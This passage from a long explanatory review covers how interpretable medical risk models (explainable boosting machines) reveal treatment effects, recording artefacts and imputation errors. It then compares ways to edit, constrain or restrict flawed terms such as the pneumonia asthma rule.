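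Two other patterns fit the treatment explanation less well. Risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. The change was more abrupt for men, which the team took as a sign that doctors applied a cut-off more strictly to them. But the database stored normal levels as zero, so the steep rise begins where the recorded values begin, and its position may be a recording artefact.

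The risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. If doctors had started an effective treatment at that point, the risk should have dropped, so the jump may only show how dangerous such low pressure is. The 2025 paper calls this feature systolic pressure, so the "diastolic" label in the 2015 paper was probably a mistake.

### Cut-offs in intensive care

The team used the Boston records to compare risk curves from the early 2000s with curves from the 2010s. For sodium and creatinine, it also checked whether treatment in the latest records changed at the same values as the risk did.

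| Feature | Pattern in the risk curve | Change over time | Treatment in the latest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then level up to 100 | Much weaker in later versions | Not reported |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 persisted | Not reported |
| Sodium | Rises above 145 mEq/L, falls from 150 | Present in all three versions | More water and electrolytes from about 150 |
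| Creatinine | Highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, lower above that | Stronger in the latest version | More continuous dialysis from 3, and again from 6 |

The sodium pattern has the best support. Patients with a severely raised level, above 155, had a lower predicted risk than those at 145, the top of the healthy range. Predicted risk began to fall at about the level where doctors gave more fluids. The team also cites an earlier study that linked undertreatment of high sodium to a higher death rate. Nobody could make this comparison for asthma in the pneumonia records.

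Two widely used severity scores for intensive care, APACHE II and SOFA, have a creatinine cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL. APACHE II assigns more risk as creatinine rises, but in the latest Boston records the risk peaked at about 3.5 and fell at higher levels. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that dialysis saves many of the patients with the highest levels and might also save patients with lower ones. *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, linked this pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The main text of the 2025 article does not repeat that figure.

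The curve could have the same shape even if earlier dialysis saved nobody. Someone whose kidneys failed years ago and who has regular dialysis can have a very high creatinine level without being acutely ill, while a level of 4 may mean that the kidneys are failing now, perhaps because of a severe infection. Dialysis became more common at 3, where the risk was near its highest, as well as at 6, so the timing of treatment doesn't show which explanation is right. A trial of earlier dialysis could distinguish them, but the article cites none.

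The changes over time are also hard to interpret. Lengerich and colleagues think that better care weakened the effect of urea and smoothed the jumps in risk with age, but changes in the patients or in record-keeping could also explain these differences. Since all three versions come from one hospital, even a pattern found in all of them could reflect that hospital's own practices.

The team did not edit any of the models. It presented the patterns as leads for people who write treatment guidelines and called for prospective studies, which follow new patients, to establish what causes the patterns.

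Dates can provide a further check, because a hospital usually knows when it changed a treatment. Lengerich, Nunnally and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Discontinuous Time-Varying Risk Factors and Treatment Benefits for COVID-19*, studied more than 4,000 hospital patients in New York. They let the risk curves change during the pandemic and looked for sudden shifts that a new treatment protocol might explain.

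### Two physicians review a model of return to intensive care

At the University Hospital Münster in Germany, clinicians reviewed every term in a model and deleted those they distrusted. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was built to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. A doctor could respond to a high predicted risk by keeping the patient in intensive care longer. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) were followed by one of these outcomes.

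The records yielded 1,423 features, many of them summaries such as the lowest heart rate in the four hours before discharge. To keep the model small enough for people to read, a program selected 80 single-feature curves and then added five heat maps.

Three people reviewed the 85 terms together: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for. For each term, they agreed on what the graph showed, checked for the four problems, and then decided whether to delete the term. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per term.

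| Problem | Terms with the problem | Deleted terms with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact in the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear meaning | 17 | 10 |

The reviewers found problems in 33 terms in total, some of which had more than one. They deleted 18 terms and kept the other 15. They deleted a term only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, but they found it hard to judge which terms met this standard.

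The reviewers' most convincing discovery concerned a blood-clotting test. The model gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The reviewers recognised from charts of the recorded values that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The lower risk came from how the hospital used to test heart surgery patients, so it would not apply to future patients. The reviewers deleted all five curves that used this test. Hegselmann and colleagues say nobody had raised the problem before.

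The reviewers also removed all five heat maps, although these were the most influential terms in the model. One combined the patient's age with how much a measure of acid balance in the blood had varied over three days. They could read the map but couldn't work out what it meant for a patient.

The paper is less clear about some of the other deletions. Its curve for the share of red cells in the blood shows a higher risk between about 25% and 28.5% than on either side, whereas doctors would expect the risk to rise steadily as the share falls. The paper presents this curve as deleted, but its full list of terms marks it as kept. The same is true of a curve for carbon dioxide in the blood.

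### What the review did to accuracy

Because so few patients returned, the team relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients the model flags. Random guessing would score about 0.06. The margins of error for this measure were roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

| Model | Terms | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUC |
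|---|---|---|---|
| EBM with every feature | 1,423 | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with selected curves | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same with five heat maps | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| EBM after the review | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | – | 0.123 | 0.665 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the review improved accuracy. The reviewed model was more accurate than the 85-term model, but the version with 80 curves and no heat maps was already at least as accurate as the reviewed one. The improvement therefore probably came from removing the heat maps, and a program could have found that by testing the model without them. The reviewers were still able to delete 13 of the 80 curves with little or no loss of accuracy.

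The reviewed model also did about as well as the boosted trees, but neither was accurate enough to guide discharges by itself. If doctors set the reviewed model to catch half of the patients who would return, about eight of every nine patients it flagged would not return.

The team then evaluated both models on 19,108 stays in the Boston database, after retraining them on the Boston records. The EBM had an AUC of 0.760 and the boosted trees 0.772. Because of the retraining, this tested whether the method and the chosen features worked elsewhere, but not whether the curves the physicians had approved did.

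The reviewers said that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when they understood a curve less. Hegselmann and colleagues expected another team would often have made different choices. They also warned that the automatic selection might have removed features the reviewers needed to recognise a problem.

The four categories did not include treatment confounding. The reviewers could still catch a treatment effect that made a curve look medically wrong, as in the asthma rule. They would probably have missed one that made a dangerous condition look only slightly less dangerous than it is.

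The Münster review was feasible because the model was small. At the same pace, reading the 4,456 terms of the 2015 hospital readmission model would take more than 200 hours.

### Finding errors in filled-in data

Hospital records have many gaps, and most programs need a number in each one. Choosing that number is called imputation. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), Chen, Tan and colleagues used EBMs to find errors caused by imputation. They were machine-learning researchers and read the curves themselves.

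Chen and colleagues began with the pneumonia records, in which all normal heart rates appear as zero. Their model assigned a risk score of −0.04 to a heart rate of zero, but it would assign 0.22 if a doctor entered the actual value of a normal heart rate, making that patient's predicted odds of death about 30% too high. The researchers redrew the normal range of the model's heart rate curve to match the score at zero.

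A different error appeared in the Boston intensive care records. The P/F ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a low ratio means the lungs are working badly. The model's risk curve had a deep, narrow dip at a ratio of about 323. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled each gap with the average of the other values, 323.6. Chen and colleagues explain that doctors often skip the measurement when a patient's lungs seem healthy. The model had therefore learned that a ratio of 323 meant low risk, which could endanger a patient who really had that ratio.

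Redrawing the curve can't fix this error, because patients with healthy lungs and patients with damaged lungs share a value. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing results their own code and retraining the model. Some of the highest values in their graph may also be mistakes in the records, a possibility they don't discuss. They describe ratios near 1,000 as healthy, but a healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of only about 500.

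Chen and colleagues also automated the search for such dips. Their program measures how sharply each curve bends at every point and marks about the sharpest 5%. If a feature's average value falls on one of these points, the program flags the feature because someone may have replaced missing values with the average. It flagged four of the 13 features in the Boston data, including one whose dip the researchers had missed by eye.

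More advanced ways of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. Two common methods estimate each one from the patient's other results or from similar patients. For the P/F ratio, both put many apparently healthy patients among those with poor lung function. This lowered the predicted risk for ill patients over a much wider range, from 0 to 800, and left no single obvious dip.

An EBM can also help explain why values are missing. Chen and colleagues trained one to predict whether a patient's sodium result would be missing, and it had an AUC of 0.98. The best predictor was a missing bilirubin result, which makes sense because laboratories measure sodium in every test panel that includes bilirubin.

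In US birth records from 2013, the father's education was missing for 10% of births because some areas still used an old form that didn't ask for it. Infants in this group had a slightly lower risk of death than average. The form can't affect a baby's risk, so the areas that used it must have differed in some other way. A model that learned to link a missing answer with low risk could become less accurate as more areas adopted the new form.

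Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy before and after their edits. They expected little change, because each edit affects only a small group of patients. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains such errors.

### Pregnancy and birth

In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues used data on 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States to train a separate EBM for each of four complications: severe illness in the mother, stillbirth before labour, early pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) and shoulder dystocia (when the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth). The authors, who included a physician, interpreted the curves themselves and did not describe a term-by-term review.

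The models were tested on hospitals that had supplied no training data, a harder test than a random split. The explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had an average AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.728 for boosted trees, 0.722 for neural networks and 0.713 for logistic regression. But hospitals in the same region may treat patients in similar ways, so the test could not rule out treatment effects.

Long-standing high blood pressure was not among the more important features for predicting stillbirth, which surprised the researchers. They suggested this was because doctors watch women with this condition more closely and deliver their babies earlier, which would be a treatment effect like the one behind the asthma rule. The curve linking body mass index to pre-eclampsia also had abrupt jumps, which they attributed to "clinical interventions". They tested neither explanation against records of the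 women's care.

The mother's height was the second most important feature for predicting shoulder dystocia, after the baby's weight. Doctors don't usually consider height a major risk factor. Taller women may have wider pelvises, but height is also related to social background, and the model can't separate these two explanations.

Other patterns remained unexplained. For example, the ethnicity term assigned the lowest risk to women whose ethnicity was missing from the records. The error bars for some racial groups overlapped, so the model's ranking of them is uncertain. Bosschieter and colleagues proposed training models with race and ethnicity and then setting those terms to zero before use, but they didn't report how this would affect accuracy. Doctors also couldn't use the shoulder dystocia model as it stands, because it requires the baby's actual weight, which isn't known before birth.

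### Curves that researchers displayed but did not audit

Magunia, Lederer and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning identifies ICU outcome predictors in a multicenter COVID-19 cohort*, used an EBM to predict survival among 1,039 intensive care patients at 27 German hospitals. The EBM was slightly less accurate than a random forest. The researchers, most of them from hospital departments, published several curves and described the values at which the risk changed. For instance, survival was better than average below age 61. They did not remove or edit any terms.

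Magunia and colleagues did deal with one treatment effect before training. They excluded 107 patients who had asked, themselves or through representatives, to stop intensive care, because nearly all of these patients died and their deaths partly reflected that decision. A second model, which predicted who would receive ECMO (heart and lung support), gave a higher probability to patients under 70 and to those transferred from other hospitals. The researchers recognised that this mostly reflected whom doctors had chosen for the treatment.

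An audit might have caught a contradiction in the paper by Magunia and colleagues. The second most important feature for predicting survival was the ratio of platelets to neutrophils, two components of blood. The text reports worse survival when the ratio is above 43.7. But the median ratio was higher among survivors (34.6) than among patients who died (23.3), which suggests that a high ratio is a good sign. Either the text has the direction wrong or the relationship reversed once the model accounted for other features. The researchers don't discuss the conflict.

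*The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues, October 2026) describes an EBM that predicts psychological distress around the time of birth. The team used answers from 288 Aboriginal mothers at six sites in Western Australia. A program picked 31 of 345 features, and the project's researchers and health practitioners cut these to 20, so they reviewed the model's inputs but not the curves it learned.

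Because the sample was small, Wang and colleagues added artificial records that imitated the real ones. With equal numbers of real and artificial records, accuracy on real mothers rose from 83.6% to 86.7%, but the AUC hardly changed (0.933 and 0.934). The team had chosen the features before setting aside the test data, which may have inflated all these figures. The artificial records also complicate any later audit, because a strange pattern in a curve could come from the mothers' answers or from the program that generated the artificial records. Wang and colleagues say that the model is not ready for clinical use.

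Studies of models other than additive ones also often display results without auditing them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis research, counted 64 studies that offered some explanation of their models. Most ranked the features by importance after training. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or tested them in practice.

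### How well the explanations hold up

The unexpected patterns fall into four groups, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Kind of pattern | Best-supported example | Evidence besides the curve | Example with only a plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | Lower risk at very high sodium | Treatment rates in the same records and an earlier study | High blood pressure and stillbirth |
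| Recording artefact | Clotting test in Münster | The hospital's change of procedure | Lower risk when ethnicity is missing |
| Sparse data | Fluctuations in parts of the Münster curves | Charts showing few patients at those values | Lower risk of death from pneumonia above age 100 |
| Medical discovery | None | – | Mother's height and shoulder dystocia |

Recording artefacts are the easiest to confirm, because someone can count the values in the database or ask the staff who entered them. Confirming a treatment effect requires a record of who received which treatment and, ideally, a trial. Sparse data is easy to suspect from a chart, but only data from more patients can show whether the pattern was due to chance.

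Nobody has yet confirmed a medical discovery from these curves. The mother's height is the most promising candidate, since the model that used it also worked at other hospitals. But Bosschieter and colleagues tested the whole model's accuracy there, not the height curve. They suggested measuring the pelvis more accurately, which could show whether height matters for the reason they proposed.

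## How can a flawed rule be repaired or restricted, and what does that do to the predictions?

A hospital that finds a dangerous rule in a risk model can change the model or limit where doctors use it. For the asthma term, Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting it or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They also named three ways to correct the 1990s neural network, which had no such term to edit: retraining it without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or recording the asthmatic patients as deaths. All of these can stop a model from rating asthmatic patients as unusually safe, but few bring its predictions close to the risk those patients would face at home.

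### What each repair does to the asthma example

In the invented hospital, 7.4% of asthmatic patients died under usual care, but 20% would have died without intensive care. For other patients, the figures were 11.3% and 12%. Suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and that asthma is the model's only feature.

| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma |
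|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Delete the asthma term | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Redraw it, reversing the sign for asthmatic patients | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Retrain without the asthma feature | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Retrain without the asthmatic patients | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Record every asthmatic patient as a death | Nearly 100% | 11.3% |
| Add intensive care to the model and predict the risk without it | 20% | 12% |

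Before any repair, the centred asthma term is −0.42 for asthmatic patients and +0.05 for everyone else. Deleting it gives every patient the baseline score of −2.11, which is a predicted risk of 10.8%. The model no longer lowers the predicted risk for asthmatic patients, but its prediction is still only about half their risk without intensive care.

Whether the deletion prevents harm depends on the predicted risk below which the hospital sends patients home. If that threshold is 10%, the hospital will now admit the asthmatic patients. But suppose the model also included age, and being young lowered a patient's score by 1. After the deletion, a young asthmatic patient would have a predicted risk of 4.3% but a true risk without intensive care of 8.4%. A hospital with a threshold of 5% would still send that patient home.

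An editor can redraw the term to produce any prediction, so they have to know which one is right. For the prediction to reach 20%, asthma would have to add 0.72 to the score, but nobody can get that number from the model or from records that omit treatment. It would have to come from a trial, better records or a doctor's judgement. Unless the editor writes down where it came from, readers of the graph can't tell a guess from a pattern learned from patients.

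Retraining without the asthmatic patients prevents their good outcomes from affecting any part of the model. The model then contains no information about asthma, and its prediction of 11.3% is right for asthmatic patients only if asthma makes no difference to their risk.

Recording every asthmatic patient as a death overstates their risk instead. Caruana and colleagues objected that it confuses care with death. Doctors would admit everyone with asthma, which a one-line instruction could also achieve, but the model could no longer show which asthmatic patients were in most danger. An accurate relabelling would change only the records of patients whom intensive care saved. In the example there are 126 of them, because 180 of the 900 in intensive care would have died without it and 54 died anyway. The records don't identify these 126 patients.

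Only the last repair brings the prediction to 20%, and it works only if the records meet the conditions for estimating risk under a stated treatment. The model also needs a heat map for asthma and intensive care together. With only a separate term for each, it would predict about 16%, because intensive care would lower every patient's risk score by the same amount. The pneumonia records didn't show who went to intensive care, so neither the Pittsburgh group nor the 2015 team could have made this repair.

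### Effects that survive through related features

In the table, deleting the term and retraining without the feature give almost the same result. The results can differ much more when the records contain features related to asthma.

Suppose that 80% of the asthmatic patients and 5% of the others wheeze, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. A model trained on both features attributes the whole difference in deaths to asthma and gives wheezing a flat graph. If the asthma term is then deleted, the model predicts a 10.8% risk of death for everyone. A model trained without the asthma feature instead treats wheezing as protective, because 8.8% of wheezing patients died, compared with 11.2% of the rest. This restores much of the false reassurance for the 800 asthmatic patients who wheeze and extends it to the 450 wheezing patients who don't have asthma.

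The same thing happens with real data. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a model that predicts income from about 48,000 US census records. The researchers left out marital status, but the trained model contained a strong stand-in for it, based on a feature for family relationships. They warn that removing a feature and retraining may only produce a new stand-in from the remaining features. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, found that a model of re-arrest gave racially disparate predictions even without race as an input.

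Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, argue that removing a feature before training also makes the problem harder to find and correct, because the effect spreads across all the features correlated with it. They therefore advise auditors to include even features a model is not supposed to use.

The pneumonia records contain an exact stand-in for asthma, because the count of ten diseases that Cooper and colleagues listed includes it. A patient with a count of one and none of the other nine diseases must have asthma. Suppose a model had no asthma term, but its curve for the count fell by 0.2 per disease and each of the other nine disease terms rose by 0.2. These changes would cancel out for patients without asthma but lower the score by 0.2 for patients with it. Retraining without the asthma column could therefore leave the rule intact, and no single graph would show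 it. To remove the exact stand-in, a team would also have to recount the diseases without asthma, though wheezing and chronic lung disease would still be partial stand-ins.

Deleting the term after training is safer, but it may not remove the whole effect. When features overlap, training can divide an effect between them, and the part assigned to wheezing or to the count remains. InterpretML has one command that deletes a single term and another that deletes a feature along with every heat map that uses it, but neither changes the terms for related features. A team can check for a remaining effect by comparing the edited model's predictions for asthmatic patients with its predictions for otherwise similar patients without asthma.

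There is also a mathematical argument for keeping a feature during training. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, set two conditions for a fair yes-or-no decision:

- Two people who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, get the same decision.
- Within each group, the decisions don't reverse the order in which the most accurate unrestricted model ranks people. A reversal would suggest that other features were standing in for the sensitive one.

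They proved that, for a broad class of models, the most accurate way to meet both conditions is to train with the sensitive feature, give everyone the same value for it when making predictions, and adjust the threshold. An additive model belongs to this class if the feature appears in no heat map. Giving everyone the same value then ranks patients exactly as deleting the feature's term would. It also makes the predictions less well calibrated. In the example, the edited model predicts a 10.8% risk of death for a group in which 7.4% died.

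A third option is to keep a related feature but remove the information it carries about the sensitive one. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that does this and loses less accuracy than banning the related features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports tests on an artificial feature that raised the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. After adjustment, the feature kept 68% to 90% of that gain.

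These methods were designed for features such as race and sex, where the aim is often to treat people alike. That aim doesn't fit asthma, which the project's doctors considered a serious danger in pneumonia. Treating patients with and without asthma alike would at best stop the model from lowering its predicted risk for asthma, but wouldn't make it raise that risk as it should.

### A kidney formula with a deleted term

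Doctors have tried both deletion and retraining on a routinely used formula that estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the blood's creatinine level. The 2009 version also used age, sex and race, and gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the adjustment could perpetuate unequal care. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, deleting the race adjustment lowers the estimates for Black patients by about 14%, so more of them count as having kidney disease.

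Researchers disagree about whether deleting the race adjustment makes estimates of kidney function more accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 review, compared several formulas with direct measurements. For Black patients, the 2009 formula with its race adjustment deleted gave the largest underestimate, an average of 12.3 millilitres a minute (confidence interval 4.5 to 20.1). Formulas that kept a race adjustment tended to give estimates that were too high. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* found that removing the adjustment improved accuracy in most studies.

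Researchers disagree partly because they choose patients for the comparison differently. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* found no bias in the original formula among Black patients whose estimated kidney function was low. An earlier analysis of the same cohort had found that deleting the adjustment helped, but it had selected patients whose measured function was low. Selecting on measured function favours patients whose estimates happen to be too high, and the same apparent error appeared among patients who were not Black.

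Refitting a formula without a term distributes the error differently than deleting the term. Deleting the race adjustment from the 2009 kidney function formula changes the estimates only for Black patients. In 2021, researchers refitted the formula without race. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, reports that the refitted version's estimates are slightly high for other patients and low for Black patients. The 2009 version is more accurate for patients who are not Black. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how a US task force nevertheless recommended the refitted formula for every laboratory in the country. The European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 formula but does not report separate values for Black patients, which amounts to deleting the race adjustment.

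The most successful repair added a missing measurement. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) reports that formulas without race were more accurate, with smaller differences between Black patients and others, when they used a second blood marker, cystatin C, as well as creatinine.

Researchers could compare these repairs because they can measure kidney filtration directly. To compare repairs to the asthma term in the same way, they would need outcomes for asthmatic patients treated at home, which the pneumonia records don't contain.

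### Forcing a curve to rise or fall steadily

If doctors know that a higher reading always means more danger, a team can require that the risk curve never falls. The usual method, isotonic regression, finds the closest such curve to the original, giving more weight to readings that many patients have. Wherever the original curve falls, the method replaces the out-of-order risk values with their weighted average.

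This makes the curve look more sensible but can make it more dangerous. The previous section used an invented blood test to show how a strict treatment cut-off makes the recorded risk drop. The table below shows two edits to that curve, assuming equal numbers of patients at each reading.

| Reading | Risk without treatment | Recorded risk | Forced to rise | Levelled at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
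| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 14.75% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 14.75% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 14.75% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 14.75% | 20% |

Forcing the curve to rise averages the untreated patients' high risk with the treated patients' low risk. This makes the prediction too low at a reading of 4, where the original was right. Levelling the curve at its peak fits the recorded deaths less well, but it comes closer to the risk patients would face without treatment at every reading where the two edits differ.

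A team can also impose the constraint during training, and users of the EBM have debated whether this is better than correcting the model afterward. In *Monotone models*, a public discussion with the software's developers, Garve preferred constraining during training because a later correction only alters what the model has already learned. Caruana replied that if there are two copies of the same feature and a team constrains only one, training can use the other to undo the constraint, and the constrained graph will still look correct. But Caruana agreed that training was the better stage if every feature needed a constraint, as one user in a regulated industry said theirs did.

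InterpretML now lets users constrain a curve during training or edit it afterwards. Its documentation generally recommends editing afterwards, for the reason Caruana gave. It also notes that the edit changes only one curve, so if the same feature appears in a heat map, the total predicted risk can still fall as the reading rises.

### Editing by hand with GAM Changer

*GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free program that lets people edit an additive model without writing code. The program shows a graph of one term at a time in a web browser. The user can select part of the graph and drag it up or down, draw a straight line between its ends, level it with a neighbouring value, force it to rise or fall, or set it to zero.

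In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues used the finished program to edit a model trained on the 14,199 pneumonia records. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers.

| Part of the model | Problem | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Age above 100 | Risk drops to that of someone decades younger | Level the curve with slightly younger patients |
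| Ages 81 to 87 | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Asthma | Lowers the risk score by 0.2 | Set the score for asthmatic patients to zero |

The first edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which accounts for the entire 0.0004 fall in accuracy. The program also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. The 2021 paper reports that a random forest and a set of boosted trees contained the same drop in risk above 100, but nobody could have seen it on a graph of either model.

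The researchers called the asthma edit conservative, because the correct score for asthma might be positive, and said more experiments were needed. They expected the edited model to give asthmatic patients an average risk, which is only roughly right because asthma still adds one to a patient's number of diseases.

The edit for ages 81 to 87 raises the predicted risk of people just below the jump so that they don't miss care, which is the cautious choice if a high score leads to admission. But the same edit could lead a hospital to deny people in their early eighties an intensive care bed if the jump arose because doctors treated the oldest patients less actively, and the hospital used high scores to decide who was too ill to benefit.

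A physician on the team edited a second model, trained on 26,564 children, that predicts who will receive treatment for sepsis. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician thought the dip might come from doctors delaying treatment to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. He or she levelled the dip in case it made sick children look healthier than they were.

For very low blood pressure, the physician kept the risk score high even though many of the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. The team noted that false alarms do much more harm in prostate cancer screening, so an editor there might lower a doubtful risk score.

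Medical knowledge also affected how strongly the physician edited. Forcing the risk never to fall as the breathing rate rose removed small dips but kept a long flat stretch. That stretch probably reflected children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but seldom need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have removed it too.

The program has several safeguards. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a chosen group such as women. It also shows which other features are unusually common among the affected patients. It keeps a history with a comment for each edit, lets the user undo any of them, and requires the user to confirm every edit before saving the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating the predictions.

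Seven data scientists tried the program for about an hour each on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. All seven already used additive models and had answered an advertisement on the EBM software's website, so they were likely to favor the program. Only two worked in healthcare. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

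The participants disagreed about what to edit. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking finance experts. One participant worried that anybody could now add "whatever relationship they want" to a model.

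### Why test accuracy cannot approve an edit

Teams normally judge a change to a model by testing it on held-out patients. This doesn't work for an edit that contradicts a real pattern in the data, because the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients.

If the invented hospital's test set contains 1,000 asthmatic patients, 74 of them will die. The original model predicts 74 deaths, and after the deletion it predicts 108. If someone redraws the term to match the true risk without intensive care, the model predicts 200. The original version therefore scores best on the test and the redrawn version worst, which is the reverse of how useful they are to a doctor deciding whether to withhold intensive care.

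A small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that an edit is safe. The edit for ages above 100 affected 28 of 5,000 patients, so overall accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.0056, even if every prediction for those patients had become wrong. Wang and colleagues call accuracy on training and test data a secondary measure, useful mainly for catching accidents such as an edit that ruins predictions for everyone.

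Test data are more informative when the suspicious pattern comes from chance or from one hospital's way of keeping records. If the low risk above age 100 came from a few lucky survivors, the edited curve should predict better in a large new group of very old patients. Wang and colleagues expected this but did not report such a test. A pattern caused by treatment will persist in new records as long as doctors treat patients the same way.

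A team would need outcomes for asthmatic patients who did not receive the usual care, or a trial of the edited model, to approve the asthma edit. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow the results. But the recorded outcome there is whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, so a model that matched the records would partly be matching the doctors' habits.

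### Restricting which patients the model covers

A hospital can also leave the model as it is and have clinicians assess certain patients instead. In the invented example, doctors would assess the 1,000 asthmatic patients as before, so nobody would have to guess the right score for asthma, and the model would still predict 11.3% for the other 9,000.

The asthma feature should stay in the training data even though the hospital won't use the model for asthmatic patients. Without it, the low death rate among asthmatic patients can lower the model's term for wheezing, and so lower the predicted risk for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. Retraining without the asthmatic patients would also prevent this.

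The restriction works only if the hospital knows who has asthma. In records like the pneumonia database, a missing diagnosis looks the same as no disease, so a hospital computer that applied the restriction using such records would miss an asthmatic patient who was too ill to give a medical history. A doctor would have to ask every patient or a relative about asthma before using the prediction.

Many clinical formulas already have restrictions like this. The Pneumonia Severity Index, for example, excludes pregnant women, and doctors can overrule it. The trials of the index tested it together with doctors' judgement, so they don't show how much of its safety came from the exceptions.

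Other restrictions follow from who was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues excluded patients with HIV because their pneumonia has different causes and outcomes, so the model has no basis for predicting their risk. Similarly, *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the studies behind the kidney formulas typically did not include people with cancer. The formulas still produce a number for these patients, with no warning that it is based on other kinds of people.

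### Restricting which decisions the model informs

Whether a prediction is safe or dangerous depends on what it is used for. Risk under usual care is roughly the right quantity for comparing hospitals' death rates, which was the original purpose of the pneumonia database, but it is the wrong one for deciding whom to send home.

A hospital could also let a high predicted risk prompt a doctor to admit someone who would otherwise have gone home, but never let a low one justify sending a patient home. The asthma rule would then do much less harm, because asthmatic patients would get at least the care they would have had without the model. It could still hurt them if beds were short and the hospital gave priority to patients with higher scores. This restriction would also defeat the purpose of the Pittsburgh project, which was to reduce unnecessary admissions.

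Cooper and colleagues proposed a milder limit, in which doctors would weigh the prediction alongside complications other than death, the likely time to recovery, whether the patient had help at home, and what the patient preferred. A doctor could then overrule a bad prediction, but would do so only if something about the patient raised a doubt.

A label can tell users about all these limits. For the unedited 2015 pneumonia model, it might read:

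- **Training patients:** adults whom 78 US hospitals admitted with pneumonia and discharged between July 1987 and December 1988.
- **Not covered:** patients with HIV, patients transferred from another acute hospital, and anyone who was in hospital during the previous week.
- **Prediction:** the risk of dying in hospital within 60 days, given the care that similar patients usually received.
- **Do not use for:** deciding whether a patient with asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain can go home.
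- **Data entry:** enter a normal heart rate as zero.

The last line shows how weak a label can be as a safeguard. A busy doctor will naturally enter 80 for a heart rate of 80, so a program that converts the number automatically would be more reliable. Similarly, software that withholds the prediction for a patient with recorded asthma is safer than a written instruction to ignore it.

### Patients whose flaw nobody noticed

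Somebody has to find a flaw before it can be fixed by editing or a targeted restriction. In the 1990s, the Pittsburgh group knew about the asthma rule but not about the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. If it had corrected only the asthma rule and put a model into use, patients in the other two groups would still have received lower risk scores.

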